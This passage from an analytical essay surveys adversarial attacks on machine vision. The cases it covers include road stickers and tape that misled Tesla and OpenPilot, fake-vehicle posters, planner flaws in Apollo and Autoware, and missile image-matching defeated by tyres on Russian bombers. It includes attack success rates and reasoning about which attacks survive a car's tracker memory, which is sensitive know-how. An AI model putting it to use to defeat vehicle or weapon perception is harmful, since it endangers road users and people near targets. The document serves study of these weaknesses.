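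Step 3 is about the rest of the machine, so experiments on a labelling network can't establish it. The simulated car's tracker remembered the stop sign, and some commercial cars also remember signs. These are exceptions to step 3 if remembering a sign counts as using the situation.

However, the tracker used only one fact about the situation, that signs don't vanish from one moment to the next, and an attack redesigned to target the whole car got past it. A check based on the junction and the traffic would give an attacker more to overcome, but it might fail at the same time as the label if both depend on the same camera and network. So whether step 3 is true depends on both the machine and the attack.

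### Preventing an error and catching it

People who blame missing understanding often merge two claims. One is that understanding would prevent the misreading, so that the sign reader would label the stickered sign "stop" in the first place. The other is that understanding would catch the misreading. The sign reader would still report a speed limit of 45, but the system would not act on it, because a speed limit makes no sense on a red octagon beside a stop line. For a sign that matters to the car's next movement,

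failure rate = share of attempts that cause a misreading × share of misreadings that nothing catches

If an attack causes a misreading in 80 percent of attempts and half of those misreadings go uncaught, the car fails in 40 percent of attempts. Halving either the misreading rate or the uncaught share would reduce this to 20 percent, so preventing misreadings and catching them can be equally useful for safety. But evidence that a system prevents misreadings is not evidence that it catches them, or vice versa.

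The human studies fit better with the idea that understanding catches mistakes than with the idea that it prevents them. Elsayed's participants made more errors when they saw an image briefly, while people with more time generally did not misread it. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones may correct the first impression. They also offer another explanation, that unhurried people have different weaknesses, which attacks computed on simpler networks don't exploit. More time may not remove the effect completely. In a cat-and-dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5 percent on altered images and 8.9 percent on controls, although the alterations may have hidden useful parts of the picture.

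People can also notice that something resembles an object without believing it is that object. Zhou and Firestone give the example of a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't look as if it is one. The output of a classifier that must choose from a fixed list can't show that difference. A guidance system could account for it if a later step treated the label as a resemblance and checked it against the scene.

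Researchers could test whether understanding the scene prevents misreadings by attacking the same sign reader with and without information about the rest of the scene and counting the wrong labels. They would also need to test it with information from an unrelated scene. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from the extra training or computation, not from knowing the sign's surroundings. The attacker would have to be free to recompute the attack for each version. If only information from the correct scene reduced the number of wrong labels, that would support the claim that understanding prevents misreadings. The claim would look weak if a system could correctly explain the junction and still misread the sign.

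Engineers could test whether a car's software catches errors without staging an attack. They could insert the false label "speed limit 45" into the software as the car approached a stop sign, and watch whether it stopped. They could also insert the same label on an open road with a real 45 sign, where the car should accept it. If the car ignored the label in both places, it would only be rejecting speed limit labels in general.

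The second half of that test matters because false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose one label in 10,000 is wrong, and a check catches 95 percent of wrong labels but rejects 1 percent of correct ones. Out of a million labels, it would catch 95 errors and reject 9,999 correct labels, or about 105 for every error caught. A car that braked hard every time the check rejected a label would be dangerous, so the check would have to be much more precise or trigger a milder response, such as slowing slightly.

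Engineers would also have to run the test at a junction that is not on the car's map, and insert the false label before the car detected the stop sign, so that the simulated car's tracker had no earlier detection of the sign to use. If the car still stopped, it would have to be using something else in the scene, such as the painted line or the crossing traffic.

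## Driving systems: from a misread sign or lane to a wrong movement

A wrong label in a single camera frame rarely changes how a car moves. An error causes a wrong movement only if it lasts for enough frames, the tracker and planner don't filter it out, and the car still has time to act on it.

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars. A single camera frame has little effect on the car's path because the software limits how fast the steering can turn. Even if one frame led OpenPilot to command a 90-degree turn, the steering angle would change by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame, and at 45 mph the car would move sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. If every frame added only that much, the car would take about two minutes to drift the 0.735 metres that put it outside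 a highway lane.

However, errors in successive frames accumulate. While the steering keeps turning one way at its maximum rate, the steering angle grows in proportion to time, the change in the car's heading with the square of time, and the sideways drift roughly with the cube. An error that lasts twice as long therefore causes about eight times the drift, and a second or so can be enough for the car to leave its lane.

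For signs and other objects, the tracker sets the minimum time a detection error must last to affect the car. It typically registers an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in several in a row. The simulations by Wang and colleagues of cars approaching altered stop signs included settings from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which registers an object after 4 frames and drops it after 6 missed frames. Another tracker drops it after 40. At 20 frames a second, the first would drop a hidden sign after 0.3 seconds and the second after 2 seconds. A car at 35 mph covers 31 metres in 2 seconds.

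The error also has to come at the right moment. The distance a car needs to stop is

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. If it first detects the stop sign closer than that, it will overrun the line. An attack that hides the sign only at close range comes too late if the car has already detected the sign and started braking.

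### Stickers and patches on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that three small stickers on the road made a Tesla steer into the lane for oncoming traffic, apparently on a closed course. The researchers had found that Autopilot recognised lanes well, so they tested whether it would also accept a few inconspicuous marks as a lane, according to their report, which C4ISRNET quotes.

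Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* links this weakness to Autopilot's ability to follow worn and broken lane lines. A system that can follow a lane from very little evidence is also more likely to detect one that isn't there. A human driver might notice the same marks but would not follow them into oncoming traffic. Sato's group notes, however, that the stickers were on a stretch of road without lane lines, where lane-keeping systems are not designed to work.

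Tesla replied that the stickers were not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. Sato and colleagues tested whether a driver would have time, counting an attack on OpenPilot as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as drivers' average reaction time to a hazard.

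The attack used computed patches that looked like dirty road repairs, on roads with normal lane lines. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, with the patches added digitally, at least 97.5 percent of attacks succeeded, in 0.9 seconds or less on average. The patch calculation had to include the car's movement, because each steering error changes what the camera records next. When the researchers left this out and averaged over random views instead, the success rate fell by at least 46 percentage points.

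They then tested the later steps separately. In a 1:12 scale model with a printed road and patch, OpenPilot's camera and software produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The researchers also tested a real Toyota Camry at 28 mph by feeding false lane positions directly into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, but in none of ten normal runs. Its lane-departure warning stayed silent because it used the same false lane positions. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average less than half a second before impact, and the automatic emergency brakes never came on.

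These tests cover every step from a printed patch to a collision, but no real car drove over a real patch. The researchers had full access to OpenPilot and did not test any other system. Attacks computed on one of three versions of OpenPilot's lane-detection network worked on another version 63 percent of the time on average.

Both studies tested older software. Tencent tested Tesla software from 2018, and later versions of OpenPilot use Supercombo, a single network that detects lanes and vehicles and plans the car's movements. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked this network by altering the vehicle ahead in recorded video. For vehicles within 20 metres, the strongest attack produced an average distance error of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. Combining the tasks in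 one network has therefore not removed the weakness. But the attack was digital, and the study did not test whether it would make a car move wrongly.

### A speed limit sign altered with tape

Researchers at the security company McAfee made a Tesla accelerate by putting tape on a speed-limit sign. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that they first computed stickers to fool their own sign classifier, and that these stickers also fooled the cameras in two 2016 Teslas. They then simplified the change until only a short strip of black tape was left. The camera still read a 35 mph sign as 85, and when the driver switched on cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards that speed.

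MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* overstates what happened. The error raised the car's target speed by 50 mph, but the driver braked well before the car reached 85. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, notes that the test in the video ends at 50 mph. He adds that the cruise control still responded to vehicles ahead, so the tape could not have made the car ram stopped traffic. The attack worked only with an early version of the feature, and only after the driver switched it on in a particular way.

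Mobileye, which made the camera, replied that the altered sign would fool a person too. If so, it was not an adversarial example, since people must still be able to read one correctly. McAfee writes that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it, but that doesn't show which number they read. A test with drivers passing at normal speed would settle the question.

Even a driver who misread the number would probably doubt it, because few roads have an 85 mph limit. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) makes this point in its subheading. With a little knowledge of the situation, the car could have caught the error even though its camera misread the sign. It only needed to check the number against the usual limit for that kind of road.

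The affected Teslas date from 2014 to 2016, and Stumpf estimates there were about 50,000. Tesla stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, according to Fortune (2020). In 2020, McAfee found that Tesla's newest cars did not appear to read signs at all, and that Mobileye's latest camera was not fooled in limited tests. By 2023, Tesla's cameras could read signs again, according to Wang and colleagues' study of commercial cars. Stumpf says the vulnerable Mobileye chip might be in up to 5.7 million vehicles from various makers, but he knew of no similar test on the other makes.

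### Altered signs and four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues' study of commercial cars is a better guide to newer systems. They drove four models from 2023 or 2024 at 5 mph towards printed signs on the roof of a parking structure. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one could read both, which gave five functions to test.

For each function, the researchers made six altered signs by using three published attack methods on each of two open detectors. Every attack was meant to hide the sign from the car. The researchers tested each of the 30 combinations three times and counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car passed all the tests with clean signs.

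Only two of the 30 combinations worked, an overall success rate of 6.67 percent, compared with 51.6 percent in the original papers' transfer tests. Both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car and succeeded in all three runs, while the other 28 failed every time.

The published rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The two methods that each succeeded once had published transfer rates of 18.9 and 46.1 percent, while the method with a published rate of 89.8 percent failed against every car. Even the vulnerable car displayed all the altered speed limit signs correctly.

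Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that works 60 percent of the time would still fail in all three runs about 6 percent of the time. The low speed also made it harder to hide a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so its camera has about seven times as many frames in which to detect the sign. But the tests measured only what the dashboard displayed, and a sign missing from the display causes a wrong movement only if the car or its driver relies on the display.

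### How remembering signs changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks did so badly partly because many cars keep signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars had stored the sign. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the sign's location, and a speed limit appeared as the car passed it. The researchers call this spatial memorization because the car stores the sign until it passes that location, however long that takes. Ordinary trackers usually delete a hidden object from memory within three seconds.

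If a single detection is enough for the car to remember a sign, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed in every frame. An attacker who wants to make a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. Suppose that each frame is independent of the others, that hiding works with probability *h* per frame, and that a false sign appears with probability *a* per frame. Over *n* frames,

chance of hiding the sign throughout = *hⁿ*

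chance that the false sign appears at least once = 1 − (1 − *a*)*ⁿ*

Over 20 frames, an attack that has a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each frame succeeds in hiding it throughout only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). An attack that has a 10 percent chance of making a false sign appear in each frame succeeds at least once about 88 percent of the time. An attack with a low success rate per frame can therefore be much more effective than one with a high rate.

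These figures depend heavily on the two assumptions, as the table shows for the same 20 frames.

| Assumption | Hiding works in 90% of frames | False sign appears in 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames, one detection is enough | 12% | 88% |
| Independent frames, four consecutive detections needed | 99.8% | 0.15% |
| All frames succeed or fail together | 90% | 10% |

If the car waits for four consecutive detections before it registers a sign, this helps an attacker who wants to hide the sign. A pattern that fails in one real frame will often fail in the next, because the view has hardly changed, so the frames are not independent. One second was long enough for three of the cars to remember a sign, but the researchers did not measure the shortest time that would work.

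Their own formula divides the approach to a sign into stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise the sign, and multiplies the hiding rates for all the stretches. They applied it to three published attacks, testing each on the kind of detector it was designed for. On average, the attacks hid the sign in 57, 87 and 48 percent of frames, but their success rates fell to 7, 45 and 5 percent once the researchers allowed for memory.

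Another published attack, from the same team as the second of these, makes a false sign appear. It worked in about a third as many frames as the team's hiding attack, but its success rate after allowing for memory was 88 percent. Memory preserves false detections as well as true ones, so false signs may be the greater danger. The tests on the four commercial cars did not include any false signs.

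Memory also can't fully explain why those cars resisted the attacks. The car without sign memory still detected all six altered stop signs, while the car that missed two had sign memory. A simpler explanation is that most of the attacks transferred poorly to the cars' networks.

### False vehicles on the road surface

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues computed posters that look like ordinary road surface but are meant to make 3D detectors report vehicles that aren't there. These detectors use camera images to estimate where vehicles are in space. In digital tests on six detectors, the posters made the detector report a vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's centre in 37 to 63 percent of attempts, compared with 1 to 8 percent for random patterns.

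A flat picture of a real vehicle fooled the detectors in 6 to 45 percent of attempts. On the detector where it succeeded 45 percent of the time, the computed poster succeeded 49 percent of the time. Most of that detector's problem was that it accepted a picture on the ground as a real vehicle, which is like mistaking a stop sign in an advertisement for a real one.

The researchers also printed a poster and tested it on a detector they had trained for their own camera. It worked in 49 percent of cases in sunlight, 28 percent in shade and 20 percent indoors. They call an error rate above 40 percent catastrophic for a driving system, but they tested only detectors, without a tracker, a planner or a moving car. They also note that a driving system would probably dismiss as noise an object that appears in only one or two frames.

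A poster that worked in about half of the frames could still get past such a filter. If the tracker needed four consecutive detections and frames were independent, it would register a vehicle in 48 percent of 20-frame approaches. The real chance could be higher, because successes tend to cluster in similar frames. But the car would still have to brake or swerve in response, and nobody tested that step.

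### Correct labels and a car that will not move

A car can also make a wrong movement when its perception system is right. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for harmless objects that make a planner stop a car unnecessarily. Their testing program, PlanFuzz, starts with a rule about what should not affect the car. For example, an object off the road should not stop the car from following its lane. The program then varies the objects within that rule and checks whether the planner changes its decision. It scores how close the planner came to changing its decision and uses that score to guide the next attempt.

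The researchers tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road made the car stop permanently on an empty road or at an empty junction. In another case, the car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it, even though that vehicle was staying in its own lane.

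One of the flaws came from the safety margin that an Apollo planner adds around each stationary object. The planner subtracts the object and its margin from the width of the lane, and if the remaining space is narrower than the car, it treats the lane as blocked. An object outside the lane can therefore cause the planner to treat the lane as blocked even when the car would fit.

The planner had the correct locations of the boxes but, unlike a person, did not treat them as irrelevant to the car's route. Missing understanding explains this error better than it explains the misreading of a sign with a sticker on it, because this error happened after recognition. But engineers could fix the flaw by changing how the margin works, without giving the planner a general understanding of roadside objects.

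Wan and colleagues also describe a Waymo car that was stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block the road. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, although there was no official explanation. Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned the opposite error, in which cars drove between cones that closed a lane. Making a car more or less cautious around all cones would reduce one of these errors but could increase the other. To avoid both, the car has to recognise whether the cones close its lane.

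### How serious is the danger?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that the danger was overstated. They reasoned that an altered sign would mislead a car only from a small range of distances, so the car would still read the sign correctly in most frames. They photographed small printed stop signs from two distances. At half a metre, one attack cut the detection rate from 65 to 29 percent. At 1.5 metres, the rate was 27 percent with the attack and 28 percent without it.

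The result at the longer distance is weak evidence, because the detector missed most of the clean signs too. The researchers had also not designed their patterns to work from many distances, and they asked whether such patterns were possible. By the end of the year, three of them had made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, although they had to change the objects a lot (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Lu and colleagues were right that an attack has to keep working as the car moves, but they overestimated how hard this would be.

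The simulations by Wang and colleagues support the sceptics more strongly, since none of the five published attacks in their main test made the car overrun a stop line. But this result depended on hard braking. When the researchers limited braking to a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, the car's stopping distance from 35 mph rose from 20 metres to 36. One of the same attacks then made the car overrun the line in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 percent with Autoware's.

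The researchers also tested a published shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians from detectors. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47 percent of runs on average, although the pattern's designers had not accounted for the rest of the car. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the pattern to account for the whole car, the figure rose to 82 percent. For stop signs, the redesign raised the attack's success rate from about 31 to 69 percent at the distances that mattered for braking. In all these tests, however, the researchers had full access to the detector, and the car was simulated.

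The evidence partly supports the sceptical view, since someone who prints a published pattern and tries it on an unfamiliar car will probably fail. An attacker who can buy or rent the same model and experiment on it has a better chance, which is roughly how McAfee's researchers succeeded. Cars of the same model often share cameras and software, so an attack that works on one may work on thousands of others. In cars other than robotaxis, a driver can still intervene, but Sato's results suggest there may not be enough time.

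When Tencent published its results, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* (Schneier on Security, 2019) that the underlying problem was much harder to solve than many people believed.

None of these studies documents a malicious attack that used a computed pattern against a car on a public road. In its 2019 reply to Tencent, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report. A year later, McAfee described its own work as "highly academic at this time". Both statements are old, and Tesla had an interest in playing down the risk. An attack could also go unnoticed, because a crash might look like the result of an ordinary misreading once somebody removes the tape or sticker.

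Activists in San Francisco deliberately stopped driverless cars on public roads with traffic cones. They did not need a computed pattern or access to the software.

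## Weapons that find targets by matching images

Some missiles and drones find their targets by comparing camera images with a stored picture or pattern of the target. In 2023, crews at a Russian air base began laying car tyres on their bombers, probably to stop the images from matching.

### How a missile compares pictures

Before launch, planners load a reference picture into the missile. During flight, a program scores how similar the current camera view is to the reference, and accepts a match if the score exceeds a threshold.

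One possible score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures. Irani and Christ (1994), in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*, explain that this works poorly when the pictures come from different cameras at different times, because changes in light alter the brightness and contrast. The simplest score that copes with this is normalised cross-correlation. If the reference has pixel values rᵢ with average r̄, and the view has values vᵢ with average v̄,

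score = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(vᵢ − v̄) ÷ √[Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²]

The score is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated pictures. Suppose the reference is a row of six pixels with values 2, 2, 8, 8, 2, 2, representing a bright object on a dark background. In stronger light the camera might record 14, 14, 26, 26, 14, 14, and the score would still be 1. But if something dark covers half of the object, the view becomes 2, 2, 8, 2, 2, 2 and the score falls to 0.63. A weapon with a threshold of 0.7 would reject the match, although the object is still there.

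In the system that Irani and Christ describe, the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, corrected its navigation by comparing the ground along its route with stored maps. It did not look for the outline of a target. It used a cruder score, turning every pixel black or white and counting how many agreed with the reference, so unrelated pictures matched on about half their pixels by chance. Moving shadows and falling leaves could spoil a match, so planners checked the maps against newer reconnaissance pictures and replaced any map whose scene had changed too much.

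Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile, uses an infrared camera to compare the target itself with a stored picture during the final approach, according to the data sheet *Storm Shadow/SCALP* (2023).

A learned detector is trained on many labelled examples rather than given a single reference picture, so it can recognise a type of aircraft from angles for which no picture was stored. It still produces a score, and designers still have to set a threshold. The effect of covering part of an aircraft is much harder to predict for a detector than for correlation matching, because it depends on which cues the detector learned. With correlation matching, anyone who has the reference picture and the new image can calculate how far the score falls.

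### When nothing matches

Designers and planners also decide what a missile does if it finds no match. Storm Shadow flies to a safe crash point, according to Defense Media Network. GlobalSecurity's *Storm Shadow / SCALP EG* describes this rule only for targets where a mistake could cause high collateral damage, which suggests planners can choose differently for other targets.

The choice depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that the best match is the real target, *V* the value of hitting it, and *H* the harm of hitting something else. On average, striking is better than refusing only if

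*p* > *H* ÷ (*V* + *H*)

If the harm would be nine times the value, *p* has to exceed 0.9. The formula works only if lives and military gains can be weighed on one scale, which many would dispute. Also, *p* must be a probability, which a similarity score isn't and a network's confidence score often isn't.

Aborting a strike when the match score is too low protects people near the target, but it wastes the missile and leaves the target intact. It also makes the defender's task easier, because the defender only has to lower the score until the missile aborts, not make it identify a bomber as something else. A failed match mattered less in the Tomahawk's map matching. If the older version found no consistent position in three successive frames, the missile flew on without correcting its course from that scene.

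A refusal rule rejects doubtful labels without understanding the scene. It can prevent a strike on the wrong object, but it can't distinguish a disguised target from an absent one.

### The tyres at Engels

In late August 2023, satellite pictures showed strange coverings on bombers at Engels-2, a base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* identified the coverings as tyres and reported them on at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers.

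The War Zone thought the tyres at Engels were most likely meant to confuse missiles that match images. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land, and a Ukrainian official said the new version used an infrared camera and a pre-loaded picture. Simple drones had attacked Engels before, but no tyres had appeared then. The article added that the tyres might have another purpose and that nobody knew how well they worked.

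There was also little chance that the tyres would be tested at Engels at the time. The new Neptune's claimed range was about 250 miles, too short to reach the base without modification, and Ukraine was not allowed to fire its donated Storm Shadows into Russia. The absence of any reported miss there is therefore almost no evidence of whether the tyres would have worked.

The best-known explanation of the tyres came a year later, in September 2024, from Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. She told an event held by the think tank CSIS that when a plane pictured from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (transcript, CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024).

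Moore was talking about software that sorts through large amounts of imagery, and about how soldiers could retrain it themselves. She named no country, weapon or test in her example, but The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents her remark as American confirmation of Russia's purpose. Given her position, she probably knew of real difficulties with such models, but her remark is evidence about vision models in general and doesn't show that a missile ever missed a bomber because of tyres.

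### Covered aircraft that drones reached

Aircraft with tyres on them have been hit. *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* (Oleniak, 2024) quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which argued that Ukrainian drones could recognise covered aircraft, since they had struck Tu-22M3 bombers at Olenya, where every Tu-22M3 was covered. But a drone can also hit a covered aircraft without recognising it, if it flies to preset coordinates or a person steers it.

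The same problem affects the better-documented strikes of June 1, 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes drones landing on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance planes, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. The video cuts out on contact, so it doesn't show any damage. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which compared the footage with satellite images, lists both A-50s as possibly damaged. Janes counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, while the SBU claimed 41 hit.

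People probably recognised most of these targets. The drones sent live video over Russian mobile networks to pilots far away, and Janes judges that the pilots likely took manual control near the aircraft. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that the operation combined manual control with artificial intelligence, and that some drones switched to a planned route "using AI" after losing their signal. It doesn't say whether the drones' software could recognise an aircraft, and a drone can follow a planned route without that ability.

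Kateryna Bondar, in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, thinks software probably helped the pilots aim. Planners had studied old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums, and she suggests that the results were used to train vision models. She also notes that no autonomous strikes have been publicly confirmed. Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, also thinks machine vision may have been used in the final approach, but finds no direct evidence of it.

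The June strikes therefore show that tyres don't stop a person with a camera from finding a plane. To learn whether they stop a machine from finding one, we would need to compare strikes by the same unaided weapon on covered and uncovered aircraft, and none of these accounts includes that comparison.

There is some evidence of machine vision failing in combat, though not because of tyres. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a January 2024 video in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The video doesn't show the cause. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw", and the institute concluded that neither side was using drones with advanced AI at scale.

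Unlike a pre-loaded missile or a detector trained on aircraft, many of the drones in that report follow a target that an operator picks on the screen. The drone stores the target's appearance at that moment, so any tyres on it are already part of the reference. Whether a covering causes trouble therefore depends on when the weapon gets its reference and who chooses the target.

### Retraining against new disguises

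Tyres are easy to photograph, so an obvious response is to add pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to the training data. Defense Express expected this to work, but Moore objected that if retraining takes six months, the other side can respond the next day with "I'll put something else on top".

Suppose that retraining takes *R* weeks, that the defender changes the covering every *T* weeks, and that each new covering works perfectly until the model has learned it. The model is then up to date for

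share of the time = 1 − *R* ÷ *T*

or never, if *R* is greater than *T*. With 26 weeks of retraining and a new covering every year, the model works half the time. If the covering changes every four weeks, it never works, but cutting the retraining time to one week would raise the share to 75 percent.

Gregory Allen, who hosted the CSIS event, contrasted this with driving. He said stop signs will be the same colour next week, whereas Russian tactics change every week, according to his colleague Bondar. A carmaker can collect pictures of dirty and damaged signs for years and most of them will stay useful, but weapons developers most need pictures of coverings that nobody has used yet.

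The formula probably overstates the strength of the defender's position. A new covering may share features with an old one, and a disguise works less well the second time if the model has retained what it learned from the first. Coverings also have practical drawbacks. Crews have to take the tyres off before every flight and put them back afterwards, and the War Zone points out that tyres could feed a fire started by even a small drone. The defender also has little evidence of whether a covering worked, because a bomber that survives may never have been a target.

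In 2026, Russian crews painted army trucks in bold black and white patterns that resemble the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. AI experts told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that no vivid pattern stays useful for long. One reason, according to Nezavisen Vesnik's Macedonian report *Нови бизарни руски тактики се шират низ бојното поле* (2026), is that the stripes could become a reliable sign of an enemy vehicle once developers retrain a model on the painted trucks. The report also says it is unclear whether the paint works at all.

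A model retrained in this way would have learned a shortcut. If Russian crews stopped painting their trucks, the model would lose its cue. If someone painted a civilian truck the same way, the model might report it as a target, which is a more dangerous error than the one the retraining corrected.

### What comprehension would add

A person who saw tyres arranged in the shape of wings on a bomber's parking stand would guess what was under them, much as a guard would suspect a moving cardboard box. The tyres might even draw attention to the aircraft, since people rarely protect things that have no value. The picture contains all the information needed to recognise the aircraft, so if a machine fails to do so, a good explanation is that it doesn't understand the scene.

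Decoys create the opposite problem. Russia also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels, according to the War Zone's 2024 article. The silhouettes have the right outline but no height, and a system that accepts one makes the same kind of error as the car detectors that reported vehicles when shown flat pictures. Someone who understood the scene could look for signs that an aircraft was in use, such as crews or fuel trucks, but a careful opponent can fake those too. In the same article, General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, says that an inflatable fighter is no longer enough and that decoys have to imitate the "pattern of life" around a real one.

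A similarity score can be misleading in either direction when the target has already been destroyed. A burnt aircraft that has kept most of its outline may still score high, and the missile will hit a wreck. If the outline has changed, the score may fall and the missile will not strike. That would be the right result, but only by luck, because tyres on an undamaged bomber could produce the same low score.

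Recognising an aircraft correctly also gives little indication of whether it can fly. The Insider's *Less than half of Russia's prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers* (2026) reports a count by AviVector, a Ukrainian group that analyses satellite images. In October 2026, Russia had 43 bombers of this type at its bases, of which 24 were operational. A system that identified all 43 correctly but classed each as able to fly would be wrong about 19 of them, or 44 percent.

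Ukraine had destroyed two others at Engels in July and August, after they had stood there without propellers. A sharp enough picture would show that the propellers were missing, and a person would infer that the planes couldn't take off. Ukraine may still have had good reasons to destroy them, since Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 and grounded aircraft might return to service. Whether the missing propellers matter depends on the attacker's goal, which the image doesn't show.

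Sometimes even a person with a clear picture can't tell whether an aircraft is a worthwhile target. In May 2026, Ukrainian drones hit two Tu-142 patrol aircraft at Taganrog that had been in storage since 2011. Militarnyi's *Tu-142 Aircraft Stored Since 2011 Moved Within a Month Before UFS Strike* (2026) used satellite images to show that Russia had moved three of the stored aircraft in the weeks before the attack. It suggests that they might have been on their way to repair or to a safer place, or might have been decoys. There is similar doubt about the A-50s hit in 2025, because Russia keeps derelict ones at the same base, according to Trench Art's *Smuggled Drones Hit Russia's Rare A-50 Radar Planes*. Understanding a single image better would not resolve these cases, because the missing information is the aircraft's history.

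Russia has meanwhile begun building aircraft shelters, a protection that doesn't depend on how a weapon recognises its target. A satellite image from June 2026 shows at least 17 bomber-sized shelters under construction at Engels, according to UNIAN's *На фоне ударов Украины РФ начала строить огромные укрытия* (2026). Neither a machine nor a person can tell from a picture whether an aircraft is inside a closed shelter.

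## Whether more or better training data closes the gap

If a network fails on scenes that were missing from its training data, developers can add those scenes, for example by retraining it on pictures of tyre-covered bombers. They can collect more ordinary images, choose images more carefully, or use adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. These remedies work in different ways, so evidence that one helps is not evidence that the others do.

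### Why more data might be enough

Scenes that are rare for one driver are common for a large fleet. A scene that turns up once in a million miles would have appeared about 220 times in Waymo's 220 million driverless miles, whereas many people would not meet it in a lifetime of driving. If a scene occurs at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance that a fleet never meets it in *m* miles is

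*e*^(−*r* × *m*)

There is about an 11 percent chance that Waymo's fleet had missed a scene that occurs once in 100 million miles, and about an 80 percent chance that it had missed one that occurs once in a billion miles. A simulator can help with these rare scenes because developers can generate as many versions as they want, but only of scenes they have thought of.

Adding examples of a change to the training data can prevent many of the errors that change causes. Zimmerli and colleagues continued training ResNet-50 on photographs, half of which had a coloured geometric pattern laid over them. They then tested the original and retrained networks on photographs from ten easily distinguished categories, using a pattern with a different shape. With the pattern at its most opaque, the original network labelled 26 percent of the photographs correctly, and the retrained one 87 percent. Both had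 the same architecture, so the improvement came from the training.

### More ordinary images

The main part of the same study compared 36 image classifiers, whose developers had trained them on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers applied six kinds of change:

- random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness
- a first family of geometric overlays
- a second, more varied family of overlays
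- artificial backgrounds behind objects cut out of their photographs
- noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

They averaged the attack success rates for the six kinds to get one figure for each model. The lowest was 10.3 percent, for the largest DINOv2. The line that best fitted all 36 models was

attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

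This gives about 36 percent for 1.2 million images and 23 percent for 22 billion. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by about three percentage points, so the line reaches zero only at around 4 × 10¹⁷ images, about 18 million times the size of the largest collection in the study.

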